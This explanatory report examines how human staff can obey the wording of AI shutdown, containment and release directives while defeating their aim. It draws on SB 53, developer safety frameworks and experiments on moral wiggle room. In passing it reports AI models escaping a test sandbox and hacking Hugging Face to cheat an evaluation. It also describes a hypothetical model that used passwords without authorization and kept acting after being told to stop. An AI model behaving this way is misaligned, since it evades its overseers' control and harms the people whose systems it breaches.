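# When human overseers honor the letter of AI safety directives but defeat their purpose

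## Orders about AI systems and the people who carry them out

A directive about an AI system is a binding instruction on what people must do with it, such as switch it off, keep it off the internet, or delay its release until someone has tested it. AI developers routinely issue such directives to their own staff, and a few US states now write them into law. Someone has to work out what each directive requires in the case at hand and carry it out, and that person may have good reasons to want the system left alone. They can disobey, or they can do what the words require while preventing the result the directive was meant to achieve. Socio-legal scholars call the second approach creative compliance.

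In this report, an overseer is a person whose job includes carrying out or checking a directive about an AI system. The word never means an AI, even where a company uses one model to monitor another. AI systems also get round instructions, but that is a different problem. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) recounts how, in July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped a secure testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, reportedly to find information that would let them cheat on an internal evaluation. This report is about the people who are then ordered to stop the models, restrict them or delay their release.

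### Three kinds of directive

A shutdown order is a directive to stop running or using an AI system, such as "Turn off the customer-service assistant tonight." A containment order limits what a system can reach, or who and what can reach it. For example, it might allow engineers to run a new model only in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, with no internet access. A deployment condition is a requirement people must meet before or while they release or use a system, such as "No launch until the outside testers have reported."

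Shutdown orders, containment orders and deployment conditions make different demands on the people who carry them out. A shutdown order usually requires one act by a deadline. Containment has to hold for every hour the model runs, which may mean months of small decisions about who gets access to what. A deployment condition takes effect when someone decides that a release is happening, so it depends heavily on what that person counts as a release.

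Real orders often combine more than one kind of instruction, such as shutdown and containment. In August 2026 OpenAI said that its upcoming model Astra had reached a threshold at which it might carry out sophisticated cyberattacks on its own. The company paused some internal work on Astra until it could put stronger security controls in place, Quiroz-Gutierrez reports. This was a partial shutdown order that also required staff to improve containment before the work could resume. Because the pause covered only some of the work, someone also had to decide which work to stop.

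### Who gives the orders

Most directives start inside a company. A manager tells a team to take a model offline, or a written policy sets out in advance what every team should do if a test gives a certain result. Both are directives, though the policy's author may have left the company by the time anyone has to apply it.

Legislatures are newer to this. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, compares the laws that California, New York and Illinois have enacted on safety frameworks and incident reporting for the most powerful models. Regulators may soon have more direct powers. In November 2026 California officials recommended that the state be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, set baseline safety standards itself and cap the use of AI to design its own successors. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s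 nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) presents these proposals, which are not law, as next steps. Companies would also develop the protocols for shutting down their models, with outside verification, so company staff would carry out the state's emergency order by following a procedure their colleagues had drafted.

Courts can also issue directives. Two days before those recommendations came out, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. Bonta wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up profits from those the suit calls risky, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. If Bonta wins, someone at OpenAI will have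 to translate the judge's order into system settings.

### Who carries them out

Engineers are at the bottom of the chain, and they are often the only people with the access needed to stop a running model or cut its network connection. Evaluators test models and report what they can do. Release managers collect the results and schedule the launch, and safety committees advise on whether it should go ahead. Users outside the developers have their own duties. A caseworker in a benefits agency may have to review each recommendation from an AI system before acting on it. That caseworker is also an overseer, probably with less technical knowledge than any of the others and more cases to get through.

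Companies name some of these people in their policies. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group advises on whether a model's risks are acceptable. Changes to the framework can be proposed by that group, the heads of safety systems and preparedness, the chief information security officer, the chief compliance officer, the general counsel and the executive leadership. The legal department runs the update process and decides which updates are necessary, and material changes go to a board committee. Several of the people whose work the framework governs can therefore help rewrite it.

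In an earlier version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, committed to keeping a Responsible Scaling Officer, to whom staff could anonymously report possible noncompliance. Since April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's board, has been able to request outside review of Anthropic's risk reports, and the trust must approve the reviewers Anthropic selects. Under these arrangements, the people who check an order need not be the ones who carry it out, and some of them do not work for the company.

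California law protects one group of overseers, "covered employees," who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of serious safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the authorities or a superior about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the state's AI safety law.

### Safety frameworks and SB 53

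A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer publishes which risks it tests for and which safeguards each finding triggers. Anthropic released its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the policy defined levels of capability and matched each to the protections it would need. Anthropic also committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put those protections in place before a model reached the next level. The company substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026 and has revised it several times since. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has chapters on a safety roadmap, regular risk reports and external review.

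OpenAI's framework, published on May 28 (OpenAI, 2026), shows how the conditional works in practice. It covers four kinds of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. OpenAI describes tiers for each risk except manipulation, where it calls its approach exploratory. For cyberattacks, a Tier 1 model offers about as much as public sources do, or some technical help with known methods of attack. A Tier 3 model can, among other things, find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them with no human involved.

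Before a release, OpenAI's staff run tests that estimate whether a model has reached a new tier, then assess the risk that remains with safeguards in place. If that risk exceeds acceptable levels, the company does not deploy the model without further measures. Otherwise, staff record why the risk is acceptable and what foreseeable conditions might invalidate that reasoning. The tests yield numbers, but OpenAI describes deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold as a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence, and the people making that judgment may already have a launch date scheduled.

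California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, was the first American law to require companies to have such a document. The statute, which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces in full, applies to developers of "frontier models", general-purpose models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or other material modification. The heaviest duties fall on large frontier developers, those that with their affiliates had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

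A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and conspicuously publish a safety framework on its website. The framework has to describe the company's approach to ten topics. They include:

- the thresholds it uses to identify models that could pose a catastrophic risk, broadly one of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident
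- the safeguards it applies in response, and its use of third parties to assess them
- its review of those assessments when it decides whether to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company
- its handling of risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets round its overseers

The company must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification.

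A large developer must also publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must summarize the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, how far outside evaluators were involved, and the other steps it took under its framework. The company must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it specifies. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. Developers must also report certain serious incidents, and the attorney general can sue for penalties.

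SB 53 leaves the content of the framework to the company, which must describe its thresholds but can set them where it chooses. "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are," Tyler Johnston, who founded the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Forlini and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*. The reason is that the companies hold much of the relevant expertise, as Ziosi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on putting the law into practice. The act relies on companies to design suitable practices and lets government bodies check their claims. Each company therefore writes the directive that binds it, and can choose wording that is easy to comply with.

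### The letter, the purpose and three ways of writing an order

The letter of a directive is what its words require on a plausible reading. Its purpose is the result its issuers wanted, as far as the text, the context and their stated reasons show it. The two usually coincide, but problems arise when the purpose covers a case that the words do not.

People carrying out a directive can sometimes read its purpose in the text instead of guessing. California's legislators opened SB 53 with findings, including that the public and the government need timely and accurate information about AI models. Near the end, they added that the act "shall be liberally construed to effectuate its purposes". An engineer with a one-line message from a manager has much less evidence of what the manager wants to achieve.

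People who draft directives have three main tools to guard against gaps. A detailed rule sets out in advance what is required, so applying it takes little judgment. Its extreme form is a bright line, which depends on one number or one yes-or-no fact, like the $500 million threshold in SB 53. A principle states a goal or a quality, such as OpenAI's "acceptable levels" of risk, and leaves people to judge what it requires when they apply it. An anti-avoidance clause extends a rule to arrangements that people make to escape it. For instance, a company might write that moving a model to other machines to keep it running counts as a failure to shut it down.

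### How much evidence there is

Few cases of AI staff gaming an order have been documented, and most are disputed. The Midas Project alleges that OpenAI has broken SB 53 at least three times in 2026. OpenAI published its framework, which includes tiers of risk, in May. Forlini and Nolan found that it then released a preview of GPT-5.6, the full GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without assigning any of them a tier in any category. The company published evaluations of GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 under an older internal policy, its Preparedness Framework, but according to the Midas Project that policy includes no assessment for loss of control. OpenAI says it is confident that it complies with the law.

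This could be a plain breach or no breach at all. In its framework, OpenAI promises to estimate risks with tiers "where appropriate and practicable", a qualifier that a lawyer could use to excuse a lot. But creative compliance has to be deliberate, and nobody has shown that anyone at the company relied on those words. The California attorney general's lawsuit is even weaker evidence of creative compliance. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta alleges that OpenAI failed to comply with its own internal policies and continued experiments despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak. If true, that is ordinary disobedience. The best evidence on creative compliance comes from other fields, especially tax and accounting, and how well it applies to an AI company is an open question in each case.

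### An invented order: shut down model M

There are so few real cases that a fictional one is useful. Suppose the head of safety at an AI company sends this message on a Wednesday: "Shut down model M in production by 18:00 on Friday."

M is a language model that works as an agent, meaning it carries out tasks step by step with software tools. "Production" is the industry's word for systems that serve real users, as opposed to those for testing and development. Customers use M through the company's public service, and the company's own programmers use it too. Another copy runs on a research cluster.

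The head of safety explains in the same message that M has been acting outside its instructions. On several jobs in the past two weeks, M used passwords without authorization, and once it continued after a customer had told it to stop. The head of safety wants M to stop acting until investigators understand why. This scenario is plausible, since OpenAI recently admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to the Attorney General of California.

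Three staff members receive the message. The first is the engineer who runs M's servers. She thinks the order is sensible, but her team's bonus depends on keeping the service available, and restarting M from cold takes most of a weekend. The second is an account manager whose largest customer has a job running on M, due on Monday, with a contractual penalty for lateness. He has read the incident reports and considers them minor. The third is a researcher who is using the copy on the research cluster to produce training data for M's successor. She is ten days into a two-week run and has not read the reports.

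None of the three wants M to do harm, and none would ignore a direct order. But the message does not define "shut down", and it leaves out who has to confirm that M is off and when anyone may turn it on again.

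## What counts as keeping the letter of an order and defeating its purpose

The account manager can save his customer's job without openly disobeying anyone. On Friday afternoon he gets the researcher to load the job onto the research cluster, where M works on it all weekend with the same tools and customer files. On Monday he emails the results to the customer himself. M stops on every production server by 18:00 on Friday, as the message required, but spends the weekend doing the kind of work the head of safety wanted it to stop.

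The Roman jurist Paulus described this maneuver in the early third century, in a passage preserved in the Digest, the emperor Justinian's sixth-century collection of legal writings. He wrote that someone who does what a statute prohibits acts against it, while someone who keeps to its words but gets round its sense acts in fraud of it. By that distinction, the account manager who moved the job acted in fraud of the order, whereas one who left M running on a production server would have acted against it.

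### How formalism invites creative compliance

The modern term, "creative compliance", comes from Doreen McBarnet, a British socio-legal scholar who studied bankers, their lawyers and the tax and company law they worked around. *Creative Non-compliance* (Meers, Halliday and Tomlinson, 2021) recounts that she described it as the "practice of using the letter of the law to defeat its spirit". In an earlier definition, she also said that it lets the avoider escape both the need to comply and the risk of punishment. The people she studied knew what they were doing, and some of them talked of "sailing close to the wind".

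In "The Elusive Spirit of the Law" (1991), McBarnet and Christopher Whelan blamed this on formalism, by which they meant treating law as a set of specific written rules and asking only whether the facts fit the words. Formalism is attractive because people can find out in advance where they stand. But to write a specific rule, a drafter has to pick a feature that officials can check and use it as a stand-in for what matters. An adviser then looks for a way to change that feature without changing what the rule was meant to control. Officials who look only at the words have to accept the result. The drafter can add another rule to close the gap, but the adviser then looks for a way around that one too.

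Their main example was creative accounting. In the 1980s British companies had to include their subsidiaries' debts in their group accounts. A company counted as a subsidiary, roughly, if the parent held more than half of its equity shares or could appoint most of its directors. Lawyers therefore set up companies in which the parent held exactly half the shares and appointed half the directors, but gave the parent's directors more votes. The parent had control, but the definition did not apply, so the debts stayed out of the group accounts. To investors, the parent appeared to owe much less than it did.

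McBarnet and Whelan continued the work in a 1999 book, *Creative Accounting and the Cross-Eyed Javelin Thrower*. They doubted that looser wording would end the problem, because companies press regulators for precise guidance and then work around it.

The order about M has the same structure as the old definition of a subsidiary. It uses "in production" as a stand-in for "anywhere M could do damage" because an engineer can check it. The comparison is a weaker guide to how often people exploit such gaps. Finance directors paid specialists to look for them and could use a successful scheme for years, while the account manager has only an afternoon and no legal help.

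### Four conditions

McBarnet's definition leaves some cases open, so it helps to split it up. An overseer complies creatively when all of these are true:

- A directive binds the overseer.
- The overseer's conduct fits a reading of the words that a competent person could defend.
- The conduct defeats the result that the directive's issuer wanted.
- The overseer intends to defeat that result, or sees that it will probably happen and goes ahead anyway.

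The account manager meets all four. The message came from someone entitled to give the order. Most engineers would agree that a research cluster is not production. M kept acting before the investigators had understood what was wrong with it. The manager had read the incident reports, so he knew this was what worried the head of safety.

Some philosophers of law would object that no defensible reading of a rule can ignore its purpose. Struchiner, Hannikainen and de Almeida (2020), in *An experimental guide to vehicles in the park*, describe a sixty-year dispute on this point. Followers of H. L. A. Hart hold that the text of a rule at least sometimes settles whether the rule covers a case. Others, following Lon Fuller, think nobody can understand a rule without considering its purpose. If Fuller's side is right about every rule, creative compliance does not exist, and the account manager simply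 misdescribed the order and disobeyed it. But the definition needs only Hart's modest claim, which is hard to deny for everyday trade terms like "production", since engineers sort servers into production and research without asking what the classification is for.

A person can meet the condition about intent without wanting the harm that the order was meant to prevent. The account manager wants the job finished and does not want M to steal another password. His conduct is still deliberate, since he knew what the order was for and chose the research cluster because the order did not mention it. The researcher, who has not read the incident reports, is a harder case. If she assumes that the head of safety approved the move, she has made an innocent mistake. If she suspects that nobody approved it and deliberately avoids asking, she is willfully indifferent, and the definition covers her too.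 The two cases are difficult to tell apart from outside because she types the same commands in both.

### What happens when a condition is missing

Creative compliance requires a binding directive to comply with. If the head of safety had written "I would feel better if M were off this weekend", the account manager could have ignored the remark, perhaps foolishly, without engaging in creative compliance.

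If no defensible reading fits the conduct, the overseer has broken the order. Leaving the job on a production server until Monday breaks it openly. If the overseer also records in the log that M had stopped, he is concealing the breach. Creative compliers may also keep quiet, but if caught, they can argue that they obeyed. The account manager can still make that argument after showing the head of safety every log, whereas the person who falsified the log cannot.

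Cosmetic compliance is closer to concealment than it sounds. In many fields, US law reduces or removes a company's liability for its employees' misconduct if the company can show it had an "effective" internal compliance program. In *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance*, Krawiec (2003) argued that little evidence showed such programs reduce misconduct, and that many may be window-dressing. The outward signs of a good program are easy to copy, and courts and regulators have trouble telling a working program from an imitation, particularly after something has gone wrong. So a company that profits from illegal conduct can publish a code of ethics, train its staff in it, and keep breaking the law. Krawiec said that most managers were probably sincere.

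A company whose compliance program is only a front has usually failed the letter of the rule too, because the legal standard is an effective program. But if a rule requires only that a program exist, an empty one satisfies the wording, and the front becomes creative compliance. A review process that catches no errors would therefore satisfy an order to "have a review process" but not an order to "have a review process that catches errors".

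Someone who honestly misreads an order does not intend to defeat its purpose. A new engineer might think "model M" means only the version customers use, and so leave the research copy alone. The outcome is just as bad for the head of safety, but disciplining the engineer would be pointless, and the remedy is a clearer message.

Delay may or may not defeat an order's purpose. The engineer who waits until 17:55 on Friday is using time that the order gave her, and M still stops when the head of safety wanted it to. Missing the deadline would breach the order. An order with no deadline, such as "Shut down M," is harder to judge. An engineer who schedules the work for next month has not contradicted its wording. But if she knew the order was urgent, the delay defeats its purpose, just as moving the job does, and counts as creative compliance.

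Malicious compliance means obeying an order so literally that the person who gave it suffers. Suppose the engineer resents the order and cuts M off at exactly 18:00, halfway through a customer's payroll run, without warning anyone. The customer is furious and the head of safety gets the blame. But M has stopped, so the order has achieved its purpose, and the damage falls on other things the head of safety cares about. A malicious complier also generally wants people to notice how badly the order turned out, whereas the account manager hopes nobody will think about the weekend again.

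### Breaking the words to serve the aim

The opposite of creative compliance also happens. Meers and colleagues studied how people in the UK talked about the 2020 Covid-19 restrictions, which among other things barred people from leaving home without a reasonable excuse. They ran online focus groups between April and August and interviewed 47 participants in June and July. Of those, 38 admitted to breaking the rules, and most of the 38 said they had kept to the spirit of the restrictions even where they had broken the letter. The researchers named this "creative non-compliance".

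The participants fairly consistently worked out what a rule was for and then judged whether their own conduct threatened that purpose. An 18-year-old woman had gone for a walk with her father, who lived alone, before the rules allowed it. She pointed out that they had stayed outdoors and two meters apart, and contrasted this with staying at his house for several days. A man of 61 compared his own breaches to driving at 80 or 90 miles an hour on an empty motorway. By contrast, several participants were angry with a senior government adviser who was found to have driven more than 200 miles to a family property during lockdown, because they thought he had combed through the regulations for a way to justify the trip.

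These figures are weak evidence of how common the behavior was. The researchers recruited through Facebook advertisements, chose participants for variety, and state that the sample is not representative. They also counted a rule as broken if the participant thought it was, even if the rule was not legally binding. And people explaining their own breaches to an interviewer have good reason to find a respectable motive. The interviews do show that people without legal training separate the words of a rule from its aim, and can use the aim as an excuse.

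An overseer could do the same. The engineer might leave M's servers running past 18:00 but cut off from every network and tool, because she thinks a hasty shutdown would erase the evidence of what M had been doing. She has broken the words of the order but may have served its purpose well. The risk is that she has a stake in the judgment she is making. Participants in the lockdown study estimated the danger of outings they wanted to go on, and the engineer is estimating the danger of a model she would rather not restart. The wording of the order may also encourage her. Ministers had repeatedly told the British public to use common sense, and some participants cited the phrase as permission. A manager who ends a shutdown order with "use your judgment" should expect engineers to treat those words in a similar way.

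### Orders with two purposes, or a bad one

An issuer may want more than one result, though the definition refers to only one. The head of safety may want M to stop acting and also want investigators to be able to examine it in the state it was in. Cutting the power at once may destroy the evidence, but keeping the machines on may leave some risk that M goes on acting. An engineer who has to choose is not complying creatively if she picks the aim she honestly thinks the head of safety would put first. She is complying creatively if she says she is keeping the machines on for the investigators but is doing it because restarting M would take her team most of a weekend. She can often message the head of safety to ask which aim matters more, whereas a taxpayer can't ask Parliament what it meant by a tax law.

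A bad purpose raises a different difficulty. An executive might forbid evaluators to put any concerns about M's successor in writing before launch, because she wants nothing on file for regulators to find. If one evaluator phones the regulator instead, he has kept the letter of the order and deliberately defeated its purpose. All four conditions hold, yet most people would say he did the right thing. It is better to use "creative compliance" to describe what someone did and to argue separately about whether it was wrong. If a fifth condition required the purpose to be legitimate, people would have to agree on whether an order was good before they could say whether someone had dodged it, and overseers who dodge orders tend to think the orders are bad.

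### The request to pause cryptography research

A recent episode resembles creative compliance but does not clearly meet the definition. In early December 2026 news outlets reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), the US government's code-breaking agency, had asked leading AI companies to pause work that uses AI to look for weaknesses in encryption. On December 5 Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. The two companies said that they had restricted access to their findings and tightened security around their most capable models, and that they were adding safeguards to prevent models from helping to develop new attacks. They did not mention a pause, but they cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries.

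Someone who read only that statement might conclude that the companies had answered a request to stop by restricting access instead. Even that would not have been creative compliance, because no defensible reading of "pause" covers research that continues under restricted access. The companies would have been declining the request, though they might still have served part of its aim. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China could steal the work. Tighter access does help against theft, so in this respect the case would resemble the lockdown walks.

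Later reporting suggests there was no substitution. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026) reports that two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused such research at the NSA's request. They said Google's cryptography research had effectively stopped in November, and one of them said Anthropic had been on hold since October. A day earlier, VandeHei had written that it was unclear whether every company had paused. If the Reuters sources are right, the companies did what the NSA asked and chose not to say so.

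Two of the four conditions are uncertain. The legal force of the NSA's request is unclear, and Reuters could not establish whether the stricter rules the agency is now considering, such as security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, would be formal requirements. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said the government is right to make these decisions, which suggests that his company treats the request as more than advice. No one has published the request's wording, so outsiders cannot compare the companies' conduct with it. Testing would be the obvious place for a gap between the request's letter and its purpose. Anthropic and OpenAI say they test their models' cryptographic abilities before release, and a team that wanted to continue its research could call it testing, though there is no evidence that any team has done so.

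### Whether creative compliance is wrong

The case against the account manager can be set out as an argument:

1. The head of safety has the authority to decide whether M runs, and the account manager took a job that includes carrying out such decisions.
2. Nobody can write an order that covers every case, so people who give orders depend on the people who receive them to handle the rest sensibly.
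3. Someone who takes such a job therefore owes the issuer an honest attempt to achieve what the order is for, as well as obedience to its words.
4. A creative complier deliberately withholds that attempt and keeps the credit for obeying.
5. When the order is about safety, strangers bear much of the risk, and they had no chance to improve the wording.

Creative compliance therefore wrongs the issuer, and often other people, unless something outweighs the duty, such as the order's bad purpose. Nearly everyone would accept that no order can cover every case, so the argument depends on whether anyone owes the issuer of an order more than compliance with its wording.

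Many lawyers think not, at least in tax. Cornut St-Pierre (2019), in *Investigating legal consciousness through the technical work of elite lawyers*, describes two opposing opinions. Some people see tax avoidance as mere planning, in which people arrange their affairs to owe less. On this view, a legislature that wanted more money should have written a different statute. Others group avoidance with fraudulent evasion, because both have the same goal and effect and the border between them is hard to draw.

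The legal philosopher Leo Katz offers a deeper defense of avoidance in *Ill-Gotten Gains* (1996), where he argues that morality itself is full of formal distinctions that people are entitled to use. Many people think lying is worse than misleading someone with a true statement, or killing worse than letting die, even when the results are the same. Someone who carefully does only what such a distinction permits is not cheating, because the distinction itself has moral weight. Katz thought much legal avoidance was like this. If he is right, showing that avoidance has the same result as a violation does not show that the avoider has done wrong.

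Rules are also valuable because people who can rely on their wording know what they may do. Lawyers call this protection fair notice. Staff lose it if a manager can punish them for violating a purpose that the manager describes afterwards, which matters to an engineer who could lose her job. Schauer (1988), in *Formalism*, noted that lawyers use "formalistic" as an insult without defining it. He took the core of formalism to be that a rule's language narrows the choices of whoever applies it, and argued that sometimes it should.

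These replies are strongest for a company facing the state. An AI developer that reads SB 53 narrowly is in much the same position as a taxpayer, since it did not volunteer to help the legislature and faces penalties if it guesses wrong. The replies are weakest for the account manager. He is an employee acting for the company, he was told in the same message why M had to stop, and he could have asked about the research cluster before using it. Katz's argument does not help him much either. The difference between lying and misleading may matter morally, but it is hard to see why the difference between two server rooms would, since a stolen password does the same harm from either one.

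### How people judge the letter and the purpose

Psychologists have asked what people without legal training think. Garcia, Chen and Gordon (2014), in *The letter versus the spirit of the law*, ran five online studies with participants recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. In three of them, each participant imagined committing one of two versions of a traffic or parking offense, then said whether they had violated the intention of the law and whether they should get a ticket. These studies had 81 participants for speeding, 61 for parking over a painted line, and 60 for disabled parking.

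| What the participant imagined doing | What this broke | Said it violated the law's intention | Said they should get a ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving at 57 mph where the limit is 55 | Letter only | 40.0% | 0% |
| Driving at 87 mph where the limit is 55 | Letter and purpose | 100% | 87.8% |
| Parking over the line, beside a wall | Letter only | 51.6% | 51.6% |
| Parking over the line, into another space | Letter and purpose | 96.6% | 96.6% |
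| Using a disabled space while disabled, in a friend's car without the plate | Letter only | 36.7% | 56.7% |
| Using a disabled space while not disabled, in a car with the plate | Purpose only | 80.0% | 33.3% |

The speeding and painted-line results show that when people have broken the letter of a law, they feel much more deserving of punishment if they have also defeated its purpose. The speeding result alone could mean that people forgive small offenses, so the researchers added the painted line, where the car is over it in both versions. In another study, 122 participants rated speeding, an undeclared $500 fee and two fish over the limit. The more they thought an act violated the law's intention, the more they thought it deserved a penalty, whether they were judging themselves or someone else. The last study, about a homeowner who shot a confused elderly man, found a similar link among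 40 people.

Creative compliance corresponds to the driver who has the plate but is not disabled. Garcia and colleagues stress that a third of participants would ticket this driver, who had broken no law as written. This shows that defeating a law's purpose can be enough for some people to want a ticket. But more participants, 56.7%, would ticket the disabled driver with the wrong plate. The difference narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance (p = .06), so it may be due to chance. Nearly a quarter of those who imagined having the plate also thought they had acted illegally, which may be why some of them wanted a ticket.

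None of these participants judged a colleague who had dodged a manager's instruction, and people may expect more of an employee than of a motorist. If people judge the two alike, most of the account manager's colleagues would see that he had defeated the purpose of the shutdown order, but only a minority would want him punished.

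## Why staff choose the narrow reading

The account manager, the engineer and the researcher all have something to lose if M stops, and any of them might read "in production" as narrowly as the words allow. But their reasons differ, so the head of safety would have to write something different to stop each of them.

### Four motives

Some staff think the order is a mistake. A tighter definition won't change their minds, and it may send them looking for another gap. They need to be given reasons and someone they can dispute those reasons with. The head of safety did give reasons in the message about M, but the account manager had read the incident reports and wasn't convinced, and the head of safety hadn't said in the message where he could take his disagreement.

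Others are attached to a system that does their work well. Some Pentagon staff were reportedly reluctant to give up Claude for this reason when ordered to remove it. They want to know what they will use in the meantime and when the system will return. An order that answers both questions gives them less reason to read it narrowly.

Pressure to deliver arises because the company has told the same person both to turn M off and to finish the customer's job. The head of safety can resolve the conflict by stating in writing that the shutdown comes first and that the company will pay any penalties.

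The last motive is self-interest, which an ambiguous order can hide. The engineer would obey a clear order even if it cost her team its bonus for keeping the service available, but if the wording leaves her a choice, she may take the option that protects the bonus. Precise wording helps most with this motive, since "turn off every copy of M, including the one on the research cluster" leaves her little to interpret. Most of the laboratory evidence also concerns self-interest. The frequency of each of the four motives among AI staff is unknown, and one person can easily have several.

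### Moral wiggle room

*Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Dana, Weber and Kuang, 2007) describes a game in which one player, the "dictator", decides how much money a stranger gets. The dictator could take $6 and leave the stranger $1, or take $5 and leave the stranger $5. *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room* (Spiekermann, 2013) reports that 74% of dictators chose the even split.

The researchers then hid the stranger's payoffs. The dictator still got $6 from one option and $5 from the other, but there was an even chance that the $6 option was the one that gave the stranger $5. The dictator could click a button to find out for free. Of the dictators, 44% never clicked, and 86% of those took the $6. Among the dictators who clicked and learned that taking the $6 would leave the stranger with $1, only 25% took the $6.

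Someone who cared only about the final split of the money would always click. Dana and colleagues concluded that many people act fairly mainly because they dislike appearing unfair, to themselves or to others. Larson and Capra (2009), in a comment also titled *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, got the same result in a double-blind version that controlled for other explanations. Spiekermann suggests, more charitably, that some players sincerely think fairness requires less of them when they are unsure of the facts.

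Sharing a decision can also give people an excuse. Marginal Revolution's *Moral Wiggle Room* (2006) describes a further version of the experiment, in which two dictators chose at the same time and the stranger lost out only if both chose selfishly. Each dictator became much more likely to choose selfishly. Orders about AI systems usually involve several people too. The account manager needed the researcher to load his job, so each could think that the other might have stopped it.

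People can also come to believe in the rule that suits them. Spiekermann describes an experiment by the economist James Konow in which pairs of participants stuffed the same number of envelopes but earned different, openly arbitrary credits for each one. The better-paid participant then divided the pair's earnings and kept 59% on average. The same people then divided money between two strangers who had been credited in the same unequal way, with nothing to gain themselves. They still favored the stranger with the higher credit, while a control group that had not divided its own earnings split the money evenly. So by Monday the account manager may honestly believe that "production" could never have included the research cluster.

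### Elastic justification

Hsee (1996), in *Elastic Justification*, separated the factors people think they should consider in a judgment from those they want to consider but know they shouldn't. He proposed that the second kind has more influence when the first kind is vague, or "elastic". Schweitzer and Hsee (2002), in *Stretching the Truth*, ran four experiments on people who held uncertain private information and had a motive to shade it. Participants shaded their reports, but the degree of vagueness in the information limited how far they went, even when the researchers held constant what participants stood to gain or lose by misreporting.

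Suppose an evaluator's tests put a model's success rate at some type of cyberattack between 30% and 50%, and the company delays the launch of any model that scores above 40%. If her manager wants to launch, she might report "about 35%" and believe she is being honest. If the tests had put the rate between 44% and 46%, she would probably report 45%. More precise tests might therefore do more to keep her reports accurate than a reminder about integrity would.

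Molleman, Nosenzo and Venema (2023), in *Ambiguity induces opportunistic rule breaking and erodes social norms*, tested rule following directly. Their 1,620 American participants moved a circle across a screen, past a traffic light, to a finish line. Each began with 20 points, worth £1 in total, and lost a point every second. The researchers told them that the rule was to wait for green, which took 12 seconds, and that nobody would punish violations. With a plain red light, 58% waited. When the light turned yellow for the last three seconds before green, only 39% did. The share who went straight through the red hardly changed, so the yellow light led people to cross who would otherwise have waited.

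But the rule mentioned only green, so anyone who moved on yellow also broke its wording. The yellow light gave people an excuse even though the text was clear, so precise drafting may not be enough. If the order says "off" but the engineer's control panel has a setting called "paused", she may use that setting as a similar excuse.

Other people's behavior worked as an excuse too. Participants who watched an earlier player move after nine seconds, with the light still red, waited only 39% of the time. Watching someone obey raised compliance only slightly, to 64%. A yellow light and a bad example together lowered compliance no more than either did alone, which suggests that some people need just one excuse.

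### What changes when someone gives an order

Dana's dictators had no instructions to follow, so their game is an imperfect model of a professional who does. Hoeft, Kurschilgen and Mill (2025), in *Norms as obligations*, added an instruction to the game. They recruited 784 Americans as dictators and asked some of them to pick a particular option, while reminding them that they were free not to. Among dictators who hadn't looked up the stranger's payoff, a request to take the smaller sum cut selfish choices by an estimated 51 percentage points. Some dictators obeyed that request even after learning that obeying would cost the stranger money too.

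This is encouraging for anyone issuing a clear shutdown order. But the request also made people less likely to look up what their choice would do to the stranger. Without a request, 32% looked, compared with 25% with one, whichever option it favored. A fee of one cent cut the share who looked from 37% to 18%. If the researcher has to open a ticket to find out whether the order covers her cluster, she may well not bother.

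These players made one anonymous choice, over about a dollar, in an experiment that took around seven minutes. An engineer has a career to lose and colleagues who can read the logs, and the harm she might cause is far greater. Her incentives are larger in both directions, so the percentages don't carry over. But some engineers who behave well when the consequences are plain will probably also take an excuse if offered one. Being watched may weaken the excuse. Hoeft and colleagues cite a study by Björn Bartling and others in which people punished players for choosing to stay ignorant.

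### Loopholes as a cheaper way to refuse

Cognitive scientists including Sophie Bridgers, Laura Schulz and Tomer Ullman have studied people who understand a request but pretend not to. In one of their examples, a child told to put the tablet down sets it on the table and carries on playing. *Loopholes* (Bridgers, Glassman and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of 260 parents about 425 children, which found that 60% of the children used such loopholes or had done so in the past, typically starting at five or six. In a second study, 55 adults read stories about children and predicted that a loophole would get a child into less trouble than refusing, and that the parent would find it funnier.

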